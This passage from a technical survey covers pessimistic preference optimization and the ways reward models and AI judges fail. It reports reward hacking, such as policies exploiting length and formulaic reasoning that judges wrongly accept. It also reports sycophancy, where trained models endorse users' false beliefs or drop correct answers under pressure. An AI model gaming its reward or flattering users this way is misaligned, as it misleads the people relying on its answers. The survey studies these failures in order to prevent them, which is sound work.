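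Most of these runs did not use the link function from the theorem. Huang and colleagues found that the large ratios could make training unstable, so they used the more general form $z^{\alpha}+\gamma\log z$ and searched over four combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The two-pass run at $\beta=0.05$ used $\alpha=1$, and all the others used $\alpha=1/4$. The smaller exponent weakens the penalty and lets probabilities grow more. For a link value of 10, the ratio $z$ is about 8 with $z+\log z$, about 320 with $z^{1/4}+\log z$, and about 22,000 with DPO's logarithm. Huang and colleagues expect a single-policy guarantee to hold for the weaker penalty too, at a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

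### Repairs that keep the KL penalty

A simpler proposal is to add an imitation loss to DPO, which directly raises the probability of good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three responses and a single comparison, in which a beats b. As with response C earlier, the DPO loss does not determine the probability of c, the worst response, because no comparison contains it. With an added term that rewards a high probability for a, the policy always answers a.

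Liu and colleagues base their theory on a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize reward, and an adversary then chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives that policy a low score. This procedure has a single-policy guarantee, but it is hard to run on a language model. They therefore reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses the reward function first and the other player chooses a policy in response. The reversed problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus an imitation loss.

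Huang and colleagues dispute this last step. Reversing the order is safe if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent is generally not convex. In the problem with the rare responses and the added prompt, the two candidate policies give Safe and Filler the same probabilities, so they have the same imitation loss and the same DPO loss whenever the data contain neither rare response. Training can then still choose the wrong policy, whatever the weight on imitation, and the slow $1/\log n$ rate remains.

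The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' proof assumes convexity, which the counterexample violates. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but its choice between two fixed reward functions is far from a real language model, so an imitation loss could still help in practice. Liu and colleagues found that adding one improved on DPO on two chat benchmarks, but it never did so in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

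A KL penalty can also work if the algorithm first subtracts an uncertainty term from the learned reward. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a single-policy guarantee for this method, and also that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with KL. With a chi-squared penalty, no uncertainty term is needed and the bound does not depend on coverage. These guarantees are for an objective that includes the penalty, so a policy scores lower for departing from the reference even if its responses are better. Huang and colleagues' theorem instead measures true reward alone.

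*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies a similar correction after DPO training. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$, where $\kappa$ is larger for responses with few comparisons, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In a small grid world, the average return rose from 0.570 to 0.609. On a language model with half a billion parameters, a simplified version left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%.

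### Data from other models

UltraFeedback does not meet the assumption that the reference policy wrote the responses. A response may be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, or the reverse, so the ratio $z$ does not measure how well the data cover it. Some of the models that wrote the responses are proprietary, so their probabilities can't be computed.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio with agreement between models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each. It then adjusts the probabilities from these versions to a common scale and scores a response by the lowest one, so a response needs support from every version to score well.

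They trained two models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval 2, taking the best pass through the data for each method:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

χPO still improved on its starting model even though its guarantee did not apply, but PEPO did better. Generating a response with PEPO takes longer, because several versions of the model must score it. PEPO's guarantee covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and response, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Barla and colleagues describe it as an open problem to prove a single-policy guarantee for general models when the data source is unknown.

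### The reward behind the labels

When preferences are labelled automatically, the theorem's most important assumption is that the labels come from the true reward. The theorem allows for random disagreement of the kind described by the Bradley–Terry formula, but not for a labeller with a different scale. If a biased labeller's choices follow that formula with its own reward, the guarantee holds for the labeller's reward instead. The guarantee bounds the error from limited data, but not the difference between the labeller's reward and the true one.

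In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of 1%, and the learned rewards are again 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 2.0 for C. At $\beta=0.2$, a KL penalty produces a policy that answers C 73% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.08. The penalty in χPO cuts C to 5% and raises the true reward to 0.38. But the policy now answers B 71% of the time, and its true reward is still below the reference policy's average of 0.59. Always answering B has a coverage coefficient of about 2, so under the theorem it counts as a well-supported policy that χPO should match.

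## Reward models trained to give low scores where evidence is thin

Chi-squared preference optimization penalizes any large rise in a response's probability, even when the comparisons already show clearly how good the response is. Other methods build the caution into the reward itself. Like Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's estimator, they judge each policy by the least favourable reward function among those that fit the comparisons about equally well, but they use neural networks as reward functions instead of weighted sums of known features.

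### The worst of the plausible rewards

Let $\mathcal{L}(r)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function $r$ on the comparisons. The plausible rewards are those whose loss comes within a margin $c$ of the lowest possible loss, and the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big),\qquad \mathcal{R}=\Big\{r:\mathcal{L}(r)\le\min_{r'}\mathcal{L}(r')+c\Big\}.$$

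The objective subtracts the reference policy's score because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Without this subtraction, lowering every response's score by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged and could make the minimum arbitrarily low.

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. Two reward functions both score A at 0.6 and B at 1.0, but one scores C at 2.0 and the other scores it at −2.0. Their losses are equal because no comparison contains C. The table shows each policy's score relative to the reference policy's score of 0.8.

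| Policy | If C scores 2.0 | If C scores −2.0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Always B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Always C | +1.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

Training on the first function alone leads to C, while the max-min objective leads to B. The max-min objective removes the extrapolation error but keeps the labeller's mistake about A and B, because both functions contain that mistake.

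Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, warn that a small $\mathcal{R}$ may contain no good approximation to the true reward, while a very rich one keeps the policy close to the reference because some function in it penalizes almost any change. Adding the true reward (1.0 for A, 0.2 for B) to the set in the example shows the second problem. Always answering A still has a worst case of −0.2, and always answering B now has one of −0.4. The best policy copies the reference, with a worst case of 0 and a true reward of 0.6, which is better than always answering B but means the policy has learned nothing from the labels.

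### PET

In May 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). PET starts from an ordinary reward model and trains it further against an opponent that searches for high scores. A policy then learns from the finished reward model.

If the opponent were a language model in training, the two networks would keep changing in response to each other, and training could become unstable. Xu and colleagues use best-of-$n$ sampling instead, which needs no training. At each update, PET does the following:

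1. It draws 64 responses to a prompt from a model that imitates the dataset, and keeps the one with the highest current score.
2. It draws another response from the reference policy, which is the same imitation model with less randomness.
3. It lowers the score of the best-of-64 response relative to the reference response, while keeping the loss on real comparisons low.

The quantity that PET minimizes is

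$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means more pessimism. The experiments used $\lambda=10$. Because PET generates new responses but collects no new labels, it is fixed-label training.

If the imitation model gives C a probability of 1%, a set of 64 draws contains C about 47% of the time. Lowering C's score doesn't raise the preference loss, so the score falls until it is below B's. PET then starts to lower B's score, which raises the loss because the labeller preferred B to A in 60% of comparisons. At $\lambda=10$, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and stops there. At $\lambda=5$ or less, the lead shrinks to zero, but no value of $\lambda$ puts A ahead.

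The opponent also has to sample an overrated response before PET can lower its score directly. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about one set of draws in 16,000. For responses that rare, PET depends on the network generalizing the lower scores it learned for similar responses.

Xu and colleagues then drop the KL penalty from the last step. They argue that a high score from a pessimistic reward model is trustworthy even far from the reference policy, so the penalty would only exclude good policies. In their analysis, adding a KL term loosens the performance bound. The bound guarantees that best-of-$n$ sampling with the learned reward does nearly as well as with any other reward function, if the data cover the resulting policy. It assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the labels follow that reward.

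The proof also treats the learned reward as the worst case for the final policy. That would follow if the set of reward functions were convex, but PET chooses the reward before the policy, so Huang and colleagues' objection to reversing this order seems to apply here too.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. They used Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger language model, to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the results of training a policy on each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

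| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a policy that almost always lost, while PET's reward model produced the best policy in the table. This is good evidence that PET removes many of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit, and that a large KL divergence does not by itself mean poor quality. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model scored with a penalty. DPO scored 38.8 and χPO 39.2, so the methods hardly differ on this task.

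PET helped best-of-$n$ sampling more. The win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples, but by only 2.6 points with 128. PET's lead was also clearer on a task that asked for positive continuations of film reviews. A policy trained on its reward scored 98.3% for positive sentiment, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 92.8% for χPO. The same language model labelled the pairs and graded the results in this task, so the test could not measure how PET handles a biased labeller.

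### P3O and PRPO

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply pessimism to a preference model. Such a model takes two responses and predicts which one wins, without giving either a score, so it can represent circular preferences. Training becomes a contest between the policy $\pi$ and an opponent policy $\pi'$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;p(\pi,\pi').$$

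Here $p(\pi,\pi')$ is the average probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the preference functions that fit the data. (The full version adds KL terms for both policies.)

This version can make the policy choose untested responses. Suppose one response, X, always beats another, Y, and no comparison contains a third, Z. If the policy always answers X, then in the worst case its opponent always answers Z and Z always wins, so the policy's guaranteed win rate is zero. By answering Z half the time, the policy can guarantee 25%, which Gupta and colleagues prove is the best possible. With rewards, pessimism gives Z a low score, so the policy avoids it.

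Their remedy is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover well. The opponent can then choose only between X and Y, and always answering X never loses more than half the time. In general, the policy's win rate against any such opponent is at least

$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ sets how far the opponents may stray from the data and $\varepsilon$ bounds how much the plausible preference functions disagree on pairs from the data. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' impossibility result for general preferences, which concerned policies that must hold their own against every opponent. The win rate in the guarantee is the one under the preferences that produced the labels.

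The practical algorithm, P3O, alternates between two updates. The first trains the policy to produce responses that the preference model predicts will beat those from a running average of the policy's past versions. The second trains the preference model to predict fewer wins for the current policy, with a penalty for changing its original predictions on responses like those in the data. PRPO does the same with a reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula. Like PET, both methods generate new responses during training but use a fixed set of preference labels.

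Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithms on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy, and on Anthropic's helpfulness conversations with an 8-billion-parameter policy. People had labelled both datasets. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a simple algorithm that trains against a reward model) and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Gupta and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge the results.

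On summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates against the reference policy than all three baselines and did not decline with further training, while DPO got substantially worse. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA did about as well as the pessimistic methods, but its responses were 40% to 50% longer. More than half of Nash-EMA's responses and nearly all of REINFORCE's were lists, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the mix of formats in the data.

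The win rate measures how often one prompted model, Gemini, prefers the new responses. Because people supplied the training labels, it is useful for checking whether the policy has merely exploited errors specific to its own preference model. But it can't reveal a flaw that Gemini also prefers, and Gemini tends to prefer longer responses. When Gupta and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for helpful and concise answers, P3O and PRPO won far more often against Nash-EMA. Gupta and colleagues had also tuned each method using Gemini's preferences, much as Li and colleagues tuned their robot agents using the true score.

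Length and list counts can be measured without a judge, and they provide some of the clearest evidence here. REINFORCE produced much longer summaries than P3O and PRPO while staying closer to the reference policy by KL divergence. A KL penalty alone would therefore have favoured the policy that exploited length.

### Learning from a family of reward models

PET and P3O keep changing the model that scores the policy. Fisch and colleagues instead choose a small family of reward models in advance and train the policy on logged pairs, much as DPO does.

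Their starting point is a weakness in DPO. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the Bradley–Terry formula fits the label best when the marked response has a 100% chance of winning. That requires an infinite reward margin, and $\beta$ only slows the policy's movement towards it. An explicit reward model gives a finite target instead. Reward-model distillation trains the policy to match that target by minimizing

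$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\rho\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss, here between $y_1$ and $y_2$. For a family $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the pessimistic version minimizes

$$\min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Although the method optimises for the worst case, its objective contains a minimum over losses. The minimum makes the policy match one of the reward models, and the KL term favours the model that requires the least change from the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that, among the policies that are optimal for one of the reward models, the max-min solution is closest to the reference.

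To test this, they relabelled the Reddit summaries with a reward model that they treated as the truth, then built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the pairs. For each set, they trained five reward models on subsets that differed in how often the longer summary won, so that the models would favour length to different degrees.

When the longer summary won half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from the family of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distilling from a single reward model did best. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias, which helps explain why using the family improved results.

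This result is more encouraging than the A and B example, but it depended on knowing what was wrong. Fisch and colleagues had distorted the data by length, so they built reward models that disagreed about length. Every label was also correct by the true reward, and only the selection of pairs was skewed. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no gain. On the undistorted helpfulness data, training with the family of five reward models gave a win rate of 65.8% against the starting model, compared with 64.2% for DPO, as judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

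### Labels that change during training

Giving low scores to responses with little data can also penalize good ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking that result from chance in small samples. In Type I, a poor response looks good, perhaps because it won its only comparison by luck. In Type II, a decent response looks bad, so training can move a good starting policy away from it.

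The paper's POWER method addresses Type I with a max-min objective over rewards. It replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which encourages varied responses and can weight some more than others. The paper proves that POWER alone can still suffer from Type II. If a good response lost its only comparison by chance, assuming the worst about its reward does not help the policy keep it.

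The full method, POWER-DL, therefore also changes the labels as training proceeds. Each label starts at 1 for the marked winner and gradually moves towards the probability that the model being trained gives to that result. Each pair changes the policy in proportion to the gap between the label and this probability. At the start, a label of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.5 leave a gap of 0.5. If the label falls to 0.55 before the prediction has moved, the gap is only 0.05, so the policy stays near its starting point on that pair. Where many comparisons support the same result, the policy can learn it before the labels move far from 1.

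On models based on Llama 3 8B and similar systems, POWER-DL outperformed DPO on two chat benchmarks, by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. But the method relies on labels that many comparisons support, so it would still learn a biased labeller's preference for B. The paper leaves reward misspecification to future work.

### When reward models agree on an error

A simpler way to find where evidence is thin is to train several reward models on the same labels and see where they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each on preferences, using different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best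 of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarization and helpfulness tasks.

Disagreement between reward models thus helps identify responses unlike those in the data. It also grew as a policy trained against one of the models. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last of these lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in preference training, and both beat single models.

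If one reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 2 and another gives them −5 and −4, taking the minimum always selects the second model's score, even though the gap between the models may come entirely from an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. All the reward models in one ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Policies trained on ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for summary quality. Ensembles that need less compute may share even more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one such design, in which the members share a single network and differ only in their output layers.

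When labels are biased, more data can make reward models agree more closely on the wrong answer. Suppose response B wins 6 of 10 comparisons with response A. The best-fitting reward makes those labels about six times as probable as the true reward does, so a cautious method might still treat the true reward as plausible. If B wins 60 of 100, the ratio is about 50 million. A max-min objective would then normally exclude the true reward, and the members of an ensemble would disagree little about which response is better.

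Language models prompted to act as judges can share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence with which four language models answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. This reward was smoother than one from a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. In a separate run with a single judge, adding the correct answer to 1% of the judge's prompts largely prevented the collapse.

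## When the labels are wrong in a consistent direction

When most judges accept the same bad reasoning, adding more judges does not help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that human raters can share errors in a similar way. Stressful working conditions might bias their judgements in one direction for a long time, and this bias would not average out as random errors do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. The statistical argument applies equally to machine labels, and one model often labels an entire dataset.

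In the example with responses A and B, a labeller that follows the true rewards but flips a quarter of its answers at random still picks A about 60% of the time. The learned reward gap falls from 0.8 to about 0.4, but A still has the higher reward. A labeller that instead adds 1.2 to B's reward for its length picks A 40% of the time, so B gets the higher learned reward.

The way people build a dataset can determine whether a judge's bias causes random or consistent errors. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first adds random noise if the order is random, but consistently favours one model if that model's answers always come first.

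### Measured biases of AI judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent 13,251 altered prompts to two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each prompt contained a question and two answers, one better than the other. Most tests made a change that should not have mattered, such as swapping the answers, padding one of them, adding an invented citation or changing the tone. The researchers also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a plain repeat, which separates bias from inconsistency.

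Position bias had almost disappeared in the 2026 judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 of their verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. Length bias had changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five 2026 judges too often switched away from the better answer once it was padded. Models trained on datasets labelled two years apart could therefore learn opposite errors about length. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the new judges at least as much as the old ones. However, the model that rewrote the answers in an emotional tone may also have made them less clear, and judges are arguably right to distrust an invented citation.

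Length bias also differs between judges released around the same time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five correctly chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Judges that also read images, like the ones that label robot data, have similar problems. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that they varied widely in their sensitivity to order and were even more sensitive to wordiness.

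Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. They are attractive for labelling large datasets because a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In several tests, the alteration moved the probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. A policy trained on those probabilities as rewards would learn from these shifts, but checking only the verdicts would not reveal them.

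A judge's preference for related models is harder to measure, because a strong model family often wins with any judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four open model families to compare the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge rated its own answers. For each family, the study compared the support its answers got from the related judge with the support the same answers got from the other three. Every family's answers got more support from the related judge, by 3.4 points (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma). The effect did not shrink when the study controlled for which answer people preferred.

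Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to other text, and accounting for that difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. However, this does not establish that familiarity causes the preference, because the same property could make a text both more predictable and better.

The judges in this experiment were older models, and 55.4% of their verdicts reversed when the answers changed places. Random inconsistency alone cannot explain so many reversals. If a judge prefers a given answer with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above 50%. Gemma's verdicts reversed on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time.

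*Play Favorites* (2025) found favouritism in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated. GPT-4 may therefore rate a chatbot highly partly because the chatbot was trained on GPT-4's answers.

How much a model defers to the user depends on how the disagreement is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they compared both answers side by side. Pairwise labelling uses the side-by-side format, but a reward model scores a reply to a prompt in which the user may already have stated an opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions where five reward models had ranked the right answer higher and measured how often they stopped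 doing so once the user suggested a wrong one. Across four sets of questions, the rates ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%.

### From tilted comparisons to a sycophantic policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this last bias carries over from the comparisons to the finished policy. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. They analyse human labels, but their mathematics does not depend on who the labeller is.

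For a prompt $x$ that contains a false belief, let $y_1$ be a response that agrees with the user and $y_0$ one that corrects the user. The tilt of the labels is the average log-odds that the labeller prefers agreement:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right].$$

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to unlimited data gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If they follow it only approximately, the tilt has to exceed a term that depends on the misfit. The result assumes unlimited data, so the learned preference for agreement does not come from having too few labels.

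Winning most comparisons is not enough to make the tilt positive. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds is about −0.1, because the log-odds against the tenth correction is negative enough to outweigh the other nine combined.

Optimization then changes how often the policy agrees. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and correcting responses, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove that the best policy's rate of agreement differs from $p$ by

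$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction, agreement rises to 41% at $\beta=1$ and to 84% at $\beta=0.2$. If the reference policy never agrees, $p=0$ and this kind of training cannot make it start agreeing.

With a strong penalty, the average rewards alone determine whether training makes the policy agree more or less often. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing responses have the lower average, and at $\beta=5$ the policy agrees slightly less often than before. At $\beta=1$, its agreement rate rises from 30% to 36%. A test with a strong penalty could therefore miss a problem that appears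 with a weaker one.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The responses were generated with explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a policy would write without those instructions.

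They then let an ordinary model write freely and selected the response with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. They had estimated the tilt from another model's responses, so this is a real test of the prediction.

A dataset can also make a model sycophantic when its labels show no preference for agreement. This happened to Olmo 3, which abandoned 32% of its correct answers under pressure after DPO, up from 12% before. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, an AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. But the models that wrote the responses differed in how often they gave in. Qwen3 32B, which wrote every chosen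 response in the pairs labelled without a judge, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing every label produced 0.6%.

### How much of the shortfall caution can control

The effect of a biased labeller on a cautious policy follows from a short calculation. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $r_L$ the labeller's reward, meaning the one that a reward model would recover from unlimited labels. Write $J^*$ and $J_L$ for a policy's average reward on each scale. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$ and a good policy $\pi^*$,

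$$J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\hat\pi)=\big[J_L(\pi^*)-J_L(\hat\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-r_L]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_L-r^*].$$

The term in brackets is the shortfall by the labeller's own standard. It arises from limited data, and guarantees such as the one for χPO put a bound on it. The other two terms come from the labels, because the labeller may undervalue the good policy and overvalue the learned one.

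To remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, let $d$ be $r_L-r^*$ minus its average over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The two label terms become $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[d]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[d]$, and their sum is unchanged. Let $b=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d^2]}$ be the typical size of the gap on the data. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) mention a similar squared error under the reference policy as a usual measure of a reward model's quality.

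An average over any policy $\pi$ can be written as a reweighted average over the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,d\right]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\;b=b\,\sqrt{C^\pi},$$

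where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. The whole shortfall is therefore at most

$$\big[J_L(\pi^*)-J_L(\hat\pi)\big]+b\left(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\right).$$

Since $d$ averages zero on every prompt, we can replace $C$ with $C-1$ under both square roots. With $b=0.1$, the labels can overvalue a policy by at most 0.2 if its coefficient is 5, and by at most 2 if its coefficient is 401. A conservative method keeps $C^{\hat\pi}$ small, which limits how far optimization amplifies the bias. It does not change $b$ or the amount by which the labels undervalue the good policy.

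In the running example, where the labeller wrongly preferred B to A, the centred errors are −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, so $b=0.6$. The table breaks down how far each policy falls short of always answering A.

| Learned policy | Shortfall by the labeller's standard | Undervaluation of A | Overvaluation of the learned policy | True shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
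| Answer B 60% of the time | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Always answer B | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

By the labeller's standard, all of these policies are better than always answering A, and always answering B is best. Staying closer to the data reduces the overvaluation, but only copying the data removes it.

More labels from the same judge reduce the error from limited data but leave $b$ unchanged, and they can make the outcome worse. The value of $\beta$ that minimizes χPO's error bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so someone with more comparisons would weaken the penalty and let the policy move further towards the responses the labeller prefers. The Olmo 3 experiments used DPO with its usual settings, and there too sycophancy grew with the number of unjudged pairs, reaching the level of the released DPO model at about 75,000.

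Whether a small amount of optimization helps depends on how the two rewards are related. Shapira and colleagues' analysis holds for any measurable behaviour, so it also applies to true quality. With a strong KL penalty, the true reward changes by about $\mathrm{Cov}(r_L,r^*)/\beta$, where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. If the labeller mostly ranks those responses correctly, small steps help despite the bias. In the example, the covariance is −0.08, so even the smallest step towards the labels lowers the true reward.

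This calculation covers only single-step problems. If a robot can end an episode early, constant errors in the reward also affect its behaviour, and centring would hide those errors.

### When pessimism fails with correct labels

The calculation assumes that pessimism controls the error from limited data, but some forms of pessimism can't. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues studied a system that draws several candidate responses from a fixed reference policy and picks one. Rewards are either 1 (acceptable) or 0, and the training data show which candidates were acceptable for each prompt. The labels are all correct, and the true reward function is among those the system considers. Pessimism here means scoring each response by the lowest reward that any function consistent with the data gives it.

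The pessimistic rule works when acceptability follows a known order. Suppose responses are ranked from safest to riskiest, and every response up to an unknown cutoff is acceptable. If any candidate is acceptable, the safest candidate must be too, and the rule picks it.

Their counterexample has infinitely many prompts and two possible responses, the usual response and the alternative. The usual response is acceptable on every prompt except possibly one, and on that unknown prompt the alternative is acceptable. On other prompts, the alternative may or may not be acceptable. For a new prompt, some functions that fit the data reject the usual response, and others reject the alternative. Both responses therefore get a pessimistic reward of 0, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. But a system that gave the usual response unless the data had shown it to be unacceptable for that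 prompt would be wrong on at most one prompt.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem with a tournament. Their method learns to tell which of two responses is acceptable when only one is, compares every pair of candidates, and returns the candidate with the most wins. If those comparisons are right, each acceptable response beats every unacceptable one, while an unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so the candidate with the most wins must be acceptable.

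The result applies to pessimism that scores each response separately. A method that took a single worst case, for a policy's average over all prompts, would choose the usual response because it can fail on only one prompt. The counterexample therefore does not contradict χPO's guarantee, but it shows that taking the lowest plausible score for each response can discard useful information. The tournament does not protect against a biased labeller, because its proof relies on correct labels.

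### Audits, mixed panels and corrections

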